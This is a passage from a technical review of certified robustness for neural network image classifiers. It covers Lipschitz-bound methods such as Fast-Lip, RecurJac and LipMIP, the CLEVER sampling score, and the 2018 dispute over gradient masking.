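$$\max_{\|y-x\|_2 \le R} \|\nabla g(y)\|_2 \ \le\ \Big( \sum_{\beta_{rm} > 0} \beta_{rm}\, s_r^+ s_m^+ + \sum_{\beta_{rm} < 0} \beta_{rm}\, s_r^- s_m^- \Big)^{1/2}.$$

The bound is pessimistic because it can count the same unit as on in one term and off in another. Near the crossing in the two-unit network, the bound approaches 0.319 as $\alpha$ grows and the units become ReLUs. This is below the layer product of 0.458 but above the true value of 0.237.

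The local bound's advantage over a global constant depended heavily on the network. Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the radius from the global constant was on average 13% of the radius from the local bound. Their claim of an eightfold improvement is based on this case. For MNIST networks trained without dropout or any similar technique, the figure was 69%.

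Hein and Andriushchenko also used the theorem to design a training method for more robust networks. Ordinary training already increases the margin, so they added a penalty on the gradients of the score differences, called Cross-Lipschitz regularization. The penalty is the squared Euclidean length of the gradient of $f_j - f_k$, averaged over all training inputs and all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$. Because it measures steepness only at the training inputs and not throughout a ball, a small value does not by itself certify robustness. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the network's decisions nor the penalty.

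They also wrote an attack to see how close their certificates came to the minimal adversarial perturbation. It replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the input and solves for the smallest change that alters the predicted class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. A binary search then places the changed image on the decision boundary.

On MNIST, the penalty increased both the certified radii and the distances the attack needed, with similar or better accuracy. Adversarial training, which mixes images altered by an attack into the training data, also increased both. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed, and the penalty did not clearly improve the certificates. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the lower and upper bounds as "not too far away" from each other.

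One of Hein and Andriushchenko's examples is a handwritten 1. The attack needed a Euclidean change of 1.1 against the network trained with dropout and 1.2 against the one trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. It needed 2.6 against the network trained with the new penalty. At that point the image was on the boundary between a 1 and an 8, and they considered the new label, 8, correct.

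The closed-form bound did not extend to deep ReLU networks. It required a smooth activation, but this was the smaller obstacle, since such an activation can be as close to ReLU as desired. The larger obstacle was the number of paths through the network, because almost every path needs separate treatment. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the sum has about a million pairs of units. With two such layers, it has about a trillion pairs of paths, because about a million paths connect each input to each score. When Hein and Andriushchenko trained a 32-layer network with their penalty, the attack needed changes two to three times as large as with dropout or weight decay, but they could not compute a certified radius for the network. They called tight lower bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

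### Fast-Lip: sorting the units and bounding each gradient entry

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), several of whom had objected to attack-based evaluation, proposed a bound for ReLU networks with many layers, called Fast-Lip, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Fast-Lip carries one interval per gradient entry from layer to layer instead of following every path.

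The algorithm starts by finding the range of each unit's input over the ball. In the first hidden layer this is easy, because the input to a unit is linear in $x$. If the unit has weights $w$ and the ball has radius $\epsilon$, its input stays within $\epsilon\|w\|_q$ of its value at the center, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm. Deeper layers need an approximation, which comes from a companion algorithm called Fast-Lin. If a unit's input $z$ can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, its output lies between two parallel lines:

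$$\frac{u}{u-l}\, z \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

For a range from $-1$ to 3, the lines are $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. Once lines replace the kinks, a formula again gives the ranges for the next layer, without a solver.

Fast-Lip then sorts the units into three groups. Units whose input is never negative in the ball are always on, those whose input is never positive are always off, and the rest are undecided. Units that are always off contribute nothing to the gradient and units that are always on contribute a fixed amount, so only the undecided units cause uncertainty.

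With one hidden layer, each gradient entry is a sum of contributions from the units. An entry's largest possible value is the sum of the fixed contributions and the positive undecided ones, and its smallest uses the negative undecided ones instead.

In the two-unit network, any ball around the crossing leaves both units undecided. The first unit contributes $(0.2068, -0.1159)$ when it is on, and the second contributes $(-0.1943, 0.0873)$. The intervals are therefore

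$$[-0.1943,\ 0.2068] \quad\text{and}\quad [-0.1159,\ 0.0873].$$

The largest absolute values are 0.2068 and 0.1159. Their sum, 0.3227, is the bound for changes measured by their largest coordinate. For a ball where both units were always on, the intervals would shrink to single numbers and the bound would be 0.0411. The layer product is 0.692 for both balls.

The bound of 0.3227 is exact here because a single activation pattern, with only the first unit on, gives both entries their largest absolute value. The bound can be too large when no single pattern does this. For example, if the two units contributed $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, each entry could reach 3, which gives a bound of 6. But the possible gradients are $(0,0)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-1,3)$ and $(2,2)$, whose absolute values sum to at most 4.

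Fast-Lip allows this error because the exact maximum is hard to find. The signs of the weights determine the worst pattern for a single entry, but the norm of the whole gradient depends on all the entries together. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) cites a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that maximizing the sum of absolute values over all patterns is NP-complete even with one hidden layer, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

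For deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats the calculation with intervals in place of the first layer's weights. It multiplies each unit's interval by the unit's outgoing weight, extends the result to include zero if the unit is undecided, and sums these intervals to get those for the next layer. At the output, it takes the dual norm of the largest absolute values and uses this norm in the formula for the certified radius. A binary search over the size of the ball improves the radius.

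The resulting bound also holds at points where the network is not differentiable. If an interval contains a unit's contributions both when the unit is on and when it is off, it also contains every weighted average of them, and therefore every value that Clarke's chain rule produces.

### What Fast-Lip could certify in 2018

Weng and colleagues tested fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100 correctly classified images per network and a randomly chosen rival class for each image. They first used networks small enough for Reluplex, a solver that finds the minimal adversarial perturbation exactly. With one hidden layer of 20 units, the minimal perturbation, measured by the largest pixel change, averaged 0.078, and Fast-Lip certified an average of 0.027. With two hidden layers of 20 units, the minimal perturbation averaged 0.068 and the certified value 0.014. For the network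 with two hidden layers, Reluplex took 11.6 hours per image and Fast-Lip about 5 milliseconds.

Weng and colleagues say their bounds differ from the exact values by a factor of two to three. For the network with two hidden layers, this is true of Fast-Lin but not of Fast-Lip, where the exact value is almost five times the bound. Fast-Lin can produce certificates without using the gradient, because its lines bound the score difference directly.

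Reluplex was too slow for larger networks, so the table below compares the certificates with the average change that an attack needed. All distances measure the largest change to any pixel. Layer counts include the output layer, and times are for one processor core.

| Network | Layer product | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack | Fast-Lip time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.00263 | 0.02512 | 0.03083 | 0.1291 | 0.22 s |
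| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.00007 | 0.01236 | 0.02216 | 0.1484 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.00001 | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.1303 | 3.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 2,048 units each | below 0.00001 | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.0235 | 78 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, 2,048 units each | below 0.00001 | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.0187 | 119 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 1,024 units each | below 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.0218 | 29 s |

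Fast-Lip gives much better bounds than the layer product here, but they loosen quickly with depth. The attack distance is about 5 times the certified radius for the two-layer network and about 270 times for the seven-layer one. The true minimal perturbation lies between the two, but on MNIST the attack distances stay fairly steady from two to four layers while the certified radii shrink sharply, which suggests that the loose bound causes most of the gap. Weng and colleagues explain that units in the last layers of a deep network are likely to be undecided. An interval also doesn't record which activation pattern produced its endpoints, so the next layer's bound can combine values that never occur together.

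Fast-Lin gave larger certificates than Fast-Lip in every row, and the gap grew with network depth. Bounding the gradient was therefore not the best way to certify a decision for these networks, even among methods of similar speed.

The comparison depends on how changes are measured. For Euclidean changes, the simple layer product beat Fast-Lip on two of the networks. It certified 0.177 on the four-layer MNIST network, compared with 0.065 for Fast-Lip, and 0.0108 on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.0033. Weng and colleagues nevertheless write that Fast-Lip outperforms the global bound. A local constant cannot exceed the global one, but a loose bound on the local constant can exceed a tighter bound on the global one. A program can avoid this by computing both bounds and using the smaller one.

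Fast-Lip did best when changes were measured by the sum of their absolute values. On the two-layer MNIST network it certified a bound of 5.10, against 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a much slower method based on linear programming. The dual norm in this case is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, so it does not matter whether the entries can all be large at once, and combining their separate intervals loses nothing.

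Weng and colleagues also used the bounds to test adversarial training. On a three-layer MNIST network, the training raised the average Fast-Lip certificate for the largest pixel change from 0.012 to 0.116. The increase may only mean that the network became easier to analyze, so it does not prove that the network became more robust. Fast-Lin's certificate of 0.173 for the trained network is stronger evidence, because it exceeds the average change of 0.148 that the attack needed to overturn the decisions of an ordinary network of the same size.

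### RecurJac: recursive bounds and other activations

Zhang and colleagues designed RecurJac to reduce how much the bounds loosen from layer to layer. It bounds every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of the gradients of all the scores. When the worst state of an undecided unit is known, as it often is, RecurJac fixes the unit in that state, which makes the remaining problem smaller.

Here is an example with one input and two hidden layers. In the first hidden layer, unit $a$ is undecided and has input weight 2, and unit $b$ is always on and has input weight $-1$. The second hidden layer has a unit $A$, which is always on and receives $a + b$, and an undecided unit $B$, which receives $2a + 2b$. The output is $A + B$. (The units may also have biases, which do not affect the slopes.)

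We can work backward from the output, one layer at a time. The slope of the output with respect to either $a$ or $b$ is 1 if $B$ is off and 3 if $B$ is on. If we keep only the interval $[1, 3]$ for each, the upper bound on the slope with respect to the input is $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$. This bound treats $B$ as on along the path through $a$ but off along the path through $b$.

RecurJac uses the fact that the whole interval $[1,3]$ is positive. Since $a$ also has a positive input weight, the slope is largest when $a$ is on, so for the upper bound it can treat $a$ as on. Now both units of the first hidden layer are fixed and the layer is linear, which means that its weights can be multiplied into those of the next layer. The input reaches $A$ with weight $2 - 1 = 1$ and $B$ with weight $4 - 2 = 2$. In this smaller network, the slope is 1 with $B$ off and 3 with $B$ on, so the upper bound is 3 instead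 of 5. (Working forward from the input would also give 3 here, but the forward order makes the same kind of error in other networks.)

In a deeper network, the smaller network left after this step still has several layers, and RecurJac applies the same procedure to it. If a unit's interval contains both positive and negative slopes, the worst state is unknown and RecurJac cannot fix the unit in this way. The recursion therefore helps more when the earlier bounds determine more of the signs.

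RecurJac also covers activations other than ReLU, provided they are continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and have a derivative between zero and some constant. The range of a unit's input gives a range for its derivative, which replaces ReLU's choice between on and off. For the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, for example, an input between $-1$ and 2 gives a derivative between 0.105 and 0.25. Fast-Lip is the special case of RecurJac for two-layer ReLU networks.

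According to Zhang and colleagues, Fast-Lip gives useful certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers, and RecurJac's local Lipschitz constants are up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those of the best method without recursion. RecurJac takes at most $H$ times as long as Fast-Lip for a network with $H$ layers, which would be at most about three and a half minutes per image for the seven-layer network in the table. A version of RecurJac that works forward from the input usually gives slightly tighter bounds but can be much slower.

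Besides providing certificates, bounds on individual Jacobian entries can rule out stationary points, where the gradient of a score vanishes. If the interval for some entry excludes zero throughout a ball, the corresponding score has no stationary point there. Zhang and colleagues found that the radius within which they could rule out such points shrank steadily as networks became deeper. Shi and colleagues, who later generalized RecurJac, judged the bounds from RecurJac and Fast-Lip to be efficient but still relatively loose.

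## Estimating the largest gradient by sampling: CLEVER and the dispute of 2018

At the start of 2018, the guaranteed bounds on the gradient gave useful radii only for networks far smaller than those needed to classify ImageNet photographs. Weng and colleagues gave up the guarantee so they could handle larger networks. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates $L$ from the gradients at random points near the input. They wanted a standard measure of robustness that would not depend on any attack, much as translation researchers use the BLEU score to grade texts from any program. CLEVER needs only gradients, which backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, can compute for networks of almost any size.

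### Directional derivatives for ReLU networks

Hein and Andriushchenko had proved their guarantee for differentiable classifiers, and the ImageNet networks use ReLU. Weng and colleagues closed this gap without Clarke's generalized gradient. They used the one-sided directional derivative

$$D^+h(x; d) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{h(x + td) - h(x)}{t},$$

the slope of $h$ at the start of a walk from $x$ in direction $d$. A ReLU network has such a slope at every point and in every direction, because the first stretch of any straight walk stays inside one linear piece or runs along a seam, and the network is linear there too. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + x_2$ has slope 1 along the line $x_1 = 0$, where it has no gradient.

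The proof follows the straight line from one input to another. Along the line, the network is a function of one variable with finitely many kinks. Between neighboring kinks, the ordinary mean value theorem limits the change to $L$ times the distance, where $L$ is now the largest directional derivative over all points of the region and all directions of length 1. Adding these bounds gives the Lipschitz inequality, and the formula for the certified radius follows as before.

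Where the gradient exists, the steepest directional derivative equals the gradient's dual norm, so on an open ball this $L$ equals the value Clarke's definition gives. The argument is more elementary than Lebourg's theorem but covers fewer functions, since a general Lipschitz function can have infinitely many kinks on a line.

### From sampled gradients to an estimate of L

The largest gradient norm among the sampled points is usually less than $L$, and no one can tell by how much from that value alone. Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, to estimate the difference.

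Suppose we draw many batches of points and record the largest gradient norm in each. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem limits the shapes that the distribution of these maxima can approach as the batches grow. After suitable shifting and rescaling, there are only three families: Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has a highest possible value. Its distribution function is

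$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \quad \text{for } y \ge a,$$

where $a$ is the end point, $b$ sets the spread and $c$ the shape. Gradient norms in a ball cannot exceed $L$, so Weng and colleagues chose this family and took $a$ as their estimate of $L$.

For example, suppose $L$ is 10 and the chance that a random gradient norm lies within $t$ of 10 is $(t/10)^4$, so norms near 10 are rare. The largest norm in a batch of 1,024 points then averages about 8.4, and the largest in 500 such batches is about 9.7. A good fit can use the way the batch maxima thin out toward 10 to recover that end point, even though no sample reached it.

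For one input $x$ and one rival class $j$, with score difference $g_j$, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw $N_s$ points uniformly from the ball of radius $R$ around $x$.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of $g_j$ by backpropagation and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest norm in the batch and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until there are $N_b$ maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the observed maxima most probable.
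6. Divide the margin $g_j(x)$ by the fitted end point $a$. The score is the result or $R$, whichever is smaller.

The overall score is the smallest of the scores for the rival classes. Weng and colleagues set $N_s = 1{,}024$, $N_b = 500$ and $R = 5$, or 512,000 gradients for each rival. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a compact ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. All 500 batches would take about 24 and 74 minutes respectively, but Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 were usually enough. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents the same procedure in IBM's general-purpose software library.

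### Whether the theorem applies to a ReLU network

*Weak Convergence (IIA)* (2018) states that the theorem's three families are the only possible limits if the maxima have a non-degenerate limit, meaning one that does not collapse onto a single value. The maxima for ReLU networks have no such limit. The gradient is constant on each linear piece, so its norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues themselves prove in an appendix for networks with one hidden layer. The steepest piece in the ball has positive volume, so a random point has a positive chance of hitting the maximum exactly. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) shows that a distribution with such a jump at its upper end has no non-degenerate limit for its maxima.

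In the network with two inputs and two hidden units, for example, the steepest piece fills 1.4% of a small square around the point where both units switch. A batch of 1,024 points has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it, so practically every batch maximum is 0.3227. That is the right answer, but a curve can't be fitted to maxima that don't vary.

A large network has so many pieces that its gradient norms look continuous, and the reverse Weibull distribution may still describe the sampled maxima well. Weng and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the fitted one. At the usual 5% level, the test failed to reject the fit for at least 98% of images on ten of their eleven networks, and for 93% to 98% on the other. This is weaker support than it appears, because they tested the curve on the same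 maxima they had fitted it to, which makes rejection less likely. Curves with different end points can also fit 500 maxima about equally well, and the maxima contain no evidence of the steepest pieces if no sample landed on them.

### CLEVER scores beside two attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the changes found by two attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack solves an optimization problem that weighs the size of the change against its success. The iterative fast gradient sign method, here called the iterative gradient attack, takes repeated small steps, moving every pixel in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Both attacks succeeded on every image tested.

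Four of the networks classified MNIST digits and four classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Each group included a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two versions of the convolutional network with different defenses. One defense, defensive distillation, retrains a network on the class probabilities that an earlier network produced. The other, bounded ReLU, caps each unit's output. The three ImageNet networks were ready-made.

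The table gives averages for changes toward a randomly chosen class, over 500 test images for the small networks and 100 for the ImageNet ones, excluding misclassified images. For each norm, it shows the attack that found smaller changes on average.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean | CLEVER, Euclidean | Iterative gradient, largest pixel change | CLEVER, largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
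| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 | 0.173 | 0.072 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 0.264 | 0.088 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 | 0.238 | 0.091 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
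| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Most of the scores look like plausible lower bounds, somewhat below the attack distance but not trivially small. The code page *CLEVER*, where Weng and colleagues published their program under the account huanzhang12, gives an example for one photograph of a bustard, which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The Euclidean scores were 0.132 for changing the label to "ptarmigan", another bird, and 0.612 for "pay-phone". The Carlini-Wagner attack needed distances of 0.160 and 0.820, respectively.

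The MNIST network with bounded ReLU is the exception in the table. Its average score is 2.565, but the attack overturned the same decisions with changes that averaged 1.923. Since a successful attack gives an upper bound, some of these scores must be too high. The average score also exceeded the attack's average for this network with both other choices of target class, and for the two networks with one hidden layer when the target was the runner-up class. Of those two, the CIFAR-10 network had an average score of 0.599, more than twice the attack's 0.262.

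Averages can hide further errors, so Weng and colleagues also counted the images in the ImageNet tests whose score exceeded the attack distance. On Inception-v3, the Euclidean score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner distance for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, compared with at most 4% on the other two networks. They describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small. They found no such errors for the largest pixel change, but those scores were five or six times smaller than the attack distances, so a moderate overestimate would not have shown up. The counts are lower bounds on the number of errors, because a score can exceed the minimal perturbation without exceeding the one a particular attack found.

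Weng and colleagues read the higher scores of the defended networks as evidence that the defenses work. For distillation, the Carlini-Wagner distances support this reading. For bounded ReLU on CIFAR-10, scores and distances both fell, and Weng and colleagues concluded that the defense was ineffective there. But on MNIST, bounded ReLU doubled the Euclidean score while the attack needed slightly smaller changes than before. A bounded ReLU unit has zero slope both when it is off and when it is at its ceiling, so the defense may have created more flat regions for samples to land in without moving the decision boundary away. The MNIST network with bounded ReLU also had the lowest rates in the goodness-of-fit test, and it was the only small network whose scores depended noticeably on the number of batches.

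An older method, published by Wood and Zhang in 1996, did much worse. It applied extreme value theory to the slopes between pairs of random points. On the MNIST convolutional network, it gave an average radius of 0.982, measured by the largest change to any pixel, but the iterative gradient attack needed only 0.264. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the function is steepest, so the slope along it is small. CLEVER avoids this problem because the gradient at a point accounts for every direction at once, though it can still miss the point where the function is steepest.

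### Goodfellow's staircase

In April 2018, Goodfellow argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the score fails for the same reason that attacks do. Both rely on the network's gradients, so both overestimate the minimal perturbation when those gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient masking.

His counterexample puts a staircase in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function

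$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of $1/c$. With $c = 255$, it only reduces the picture to the usual 8-bit precision, which hardly affects what the network does. But $h$ is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of the combined network is zero at almost every point.

We can test this with the score difference $g(x) = 2 - 4x$ and the input $x = 0$. Without the staircase, $L$ is 4 and the decision changes at 0.5. With the staircase, the decision changes just past $127/255$, or about 0.498, but every sampled gradient is zero, however many points we draw. The estimate of $L$ is therefore zero, the margin divided by it is infinite, and the score equals the cap $R$. For $R = 1$, the score is about twice the distance to a harmful input.

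The theory behind CLEVER covers only Lipschitz functions, and a staircase is not Lipschitz. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction $\delta$ of the step. In the example, the slope on a ramp is $4/\delta$, which is finite, so the function is Lipschitz. With $\delta = 10^{-8}$, the true $L$ is 400 million, but there is a 99.5% probability that all 512,000 sampled points land on flat parts, in which case the score is again 1.

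For pictures, the ramps must be even narrower, because every pixel has its own staircase and a single pixel on a ramp makes the gradient nonzero. In a picture with 784 pixels, $\delta$ would have to be well below $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ for 512,000 samples to miss all the ramps. Goodfellow's published plot uses ramps one fifth as wide as the steps, so nearly every random picture would have at least one pixel on a ramp. The mathematical point still holds, because $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, but a network that makes CLEVER fail completely in this way is an artificial construction. The MNIST network with bounded ReLU is better evidence of a practical problem, since nobody had designed it to make CLEVER fail.

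Goodfellow also argued that, because a program rounds numbers to a finite number of bits, any function it computes changes in jumps and is either constant or not Lipschitz. Rounding can also turn a small gradient into zero. For example, a sigmoid unit with input 20 has a true slope of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In single precision its output rounds to exactly 1, so the usual formula for the slope, output × (1 − output), returns 0.

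He allowed that someone who knows about the masking may be able to remove it and get a reasonable estimate. He was more worried that CLEVER can fail without warning, because it returns a high score both for a robust network and for one whose gradients have vanished. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) described the usual check for suspected masking as building an attack that succeeds where standard ones fail. Confirming a CLEVER score this way would require an attack, which CLEVER was meant to avoid. The paper proposed measuring the degree of masking instead.

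### The reply and the second-order score

Weng and colleagues rejected the criticism, calling it "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper" on their code page. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered more fully that October in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, where they argued that the score is a tool for a network's designer, who can see every layer. The designer computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the layers' formulas rather than comparing outputs at neighboring inputs. The tiny jumps caused by rounding therefore do not make the computed gradient zero.

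That is a good answer to the claim that finite precision turns every network into a staircase, but it does not settle the problem of vanishing gradients. Weng and colleagues reply that they avoid saturation by taking gradients of the raw class scores. This removes only the final function that converts scores into probabilities, whereas Goodfellow's example was about sigmoid units inside the network. Weng and colleagues also expect some of their many random samples to fall outside any small masked region around the input, but this would not help if the flat parts extend through the whole ball.

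For the staircase, they adopted Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had developed for attacks. The program applies $h$ when it computes the scores but treats $h$ as the identity when it computes the gradient, because $h(x) \approx x$. In the one-dimensional example, this restores the slope of 4 and gives a score of 0.5, close to the true 0.498.

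Weng and colleagues tested it on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with two transformations that mask gradients. One cut each color channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. With a random target class, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG. They concluded, as they had expected, that the transformations add no robustness of their own.

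Coarser rounding makes the approximation unreliable, however. Consider $g(x) = 2 - 4x$ again, with an input of 0.37 and 3-bit precision, which sets the lowest five of the eight bits to zero. The transformation lowers 0.37 to 0.251, where the margin is 0.996, and dividing by the slope of 4 gives a score of 0.249. But the transformed value next jumps at inputs of 0.376 and 0.502, and the second jump changes the decision at a distance of only 0.132. The score is almost twice that distance, even though the slope of the underlying network is exact. The theorem behind CLEVER does not cover a function with jumps, because such a function has no finite $L$, and using the slope of the underlying network instead does not change that.

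Weng and colleagues also did not address the version with ramps, which does satisfy the Lipschitz assumption. Automatic differentiation correctly returns zero for it at almost every sampled point. A designer who notices the ramps can treat them as the identity too, but Goodfellow had already conceded this. Weng and colleagues gave no method for finding masking that nobody knows about.

The same paper introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. It uses the gradient at the input itself and a limit on how quickly the gradient can change nearby. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, $b$ the dual norm of the gradient at $x$, and $a$ the largest norm in the ball of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Taylor's theorem gives

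$$g_j(x + \delta) \ge \gamma - b\,\|\delta\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at

$$\|\delta\| = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a},$$

and the radius is this number or $R$, whichever is smaller. For $g(x) = 2 - 3x - x^2$ at $x = 0$ with $R = 1$, the steepest slope in the ball is 5, so the first-order radius is 0.4. The second-order formula, with $\gamma = 2$, $b = 3$ and $a = 2$, gives 0.562, which is exactly where the function reaches zero.

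If $a$ is correct, this is a valid guarantee. Weng and colleagues again estimated $a$ by sampling and fitting, so the second-order score has the same weakness as the original. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, the second-order score was larger for 82% of the images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. If both scores were proven bounds, the larger would always be better, but because they are estimates, the larger may simply have the greater error.

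### Why an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound

Goodfellow's objection, stated in the abstract, is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER raises the largest sampled gradient norm by an amount that depends on the assumed distribution, and if that amount is too small, the radius can be too large. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a thesis that reviews methods for estimating $L$, Luo (2025) credits CLEVER with scaling to large networks and often giving tight estimates, but not with providing formal certificates.

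More samples do not solve the problem. If the gradient were steeper than any seen so far in even a hundred-thousandth of the ball, at least one of 512,000 random points would land there with a probability of more than 99%. Sampling can thus make it nearly certain that any steeper regions are rare, but a certificate has to rule them out entirely, because an adversary chooses the input rather than drawing it at random.

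In high dimensions, an important region can have almost no volume. The ball of radius 2.5 around an MNIST image fills about $10^{-236}$ of the Euclidean ball of radius 5, so uniformly drawn points never land there in practice. With a random target class, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes that averaged between 1.8 and 2.2 on the four MNIST networks. The sampling therefore misses the part of the ball that contains the adversarial images at those distances and the paths that lead to them.

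## Computing the local Lipschitz constant exactly, 2020 to 2022

In 2018, nobody could check CLEVER's estimates or Fast-Lip's bounds against the true local Lipschitz constant, because no program computed it for networks with several layers. Jordan and Dimakis published such a program for ReLU networks, LipMIP, in 2020. It takes about a minute on a network with 60 hidden units, so it is too slow for image classifiers of ordinary size. It is mainly useful for checking the accuracy of faster methods.

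### A theorem for several outputs

The generalized gradient gives $L$ for a single score difference. Jordan and Dimakis wanted a result that covers all the outputs of a network together, with any norm for the change in the input and any norm for the change in the output. With several outputs, the gradient becomes the Jacobian, and Clarke's definition gives a generalized Jacobian $\partial f(x)$ in the same way. The size of a matrix $M$ is its operator norm, the largest output change it can produce from an input change of size 1:

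$$\|M\|_{\alpha\to\beta} = \max_{\|v\|_\alpha \le 1} \|Mv\|_\beta .$$

Their theorem states that for every Lipschitz function $f$ on a region $X$,

$$L(f, X) = \sup\big\{ \|M\|_{\alpha\to\beta} \ :\ M \in \partial f(x),\ x \in X \big\}.$$

With one output, the operator norm is the dual norm of the gradient, and this is the equality that held for score differences.

The mean value theorem does not hold for functions with several outputs. The point $(\cos t, \sin t)$ returns to its start after a full turn, but its derivative is never zero. Jordan and Dimakis therefore combine the outputs into a weighted sum, using a weight vector $c$ whose dual norm is at most 1. For the right choice of $c$, the change in this sum equals the norm of the change in the output. Along the straight line between two inputs, the sum is a Lipschitz function of one variable, so it has a derivative almost everywhere.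 A lemma then shows that the Jacobians at differentiable points bound these derivatives, even if the line runs along a boundary where the network is not differentiable.

They state the theorem for any open region, but the proof needs the line segment between any two inputs to stay inside the region. Suppose a function is 0 up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 1.1$ and stays there. On the union of the intervals $(0, 1)$ and $(1.1, 2)$, its gradient is zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 10. The balls and boxes used in robustness analysis are convex, so the theorem holds for them.

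### When the chain rule is exact

Applying the theorem requires generalized Jacobians, but neural network software computes only the chain rule's result. For the identity function written as $2x - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, PyTorch returned a slope of 2 at zero instead of 1. A random sample would almost never include zero, but a program that searches for the largest gradient would select it and report $L = 2$.

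Jordan and Dimakis found a condition, called general position, that rules out such errors. A unit's kernel is the set of network inputs at which the unit's own input is zero. A network with $d$ inputs is in general position if, for every group of $k$ units, the kernels intersect in finitely many flat pieces of dimension $d - k$, or not at all. With two inputs, for example, each kernel is a bent line, two kernels may cross at isolated points, and three never meet. The identity network is not in general position because it has one input and two kernels that meet at zero.

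In general position, the chain rule gives exactly the generalized Jacobian if the derivative of ReLU at zero can take every value in $[0,1]$. The proof adds the units one at a time, starting with the shallowest, and shows that each new kernel cuts every neighboring linear piece in two. A point on $k$ kernels therefore borders $2^k$ pieces, one for each on-off combination of the $k$ units, so the chain rule can't combine states that no input produces. Values strictly between 0 and 1 only add weighted averages, which the convex hull already contains.

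Almost every network satisfies the condition. For a fixed architecture, the exceptions have measure zero among all possible weights and biases, since a new unit causes trouble only if its kernel contains one of finitely many existing intersections, and almost any change to its bias prevents that. If we change the identity network to

$$2x - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x - 0.001),$$

it is in general position. It also really has a slope of 2 now, between $-0.001$ and 0. General position has made the chain rule correct by changing the function.

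A result that holds for almost all weights may fail for specially chosen ones. For example, in a network without biases, all the kernels of the first layer pass through the origin, so a network with more first-layer units than inputs is not in general position. The chain rule may then return too large a set, as it did for the zero network, but the certificate is still correct.

### Why exact computation is hard

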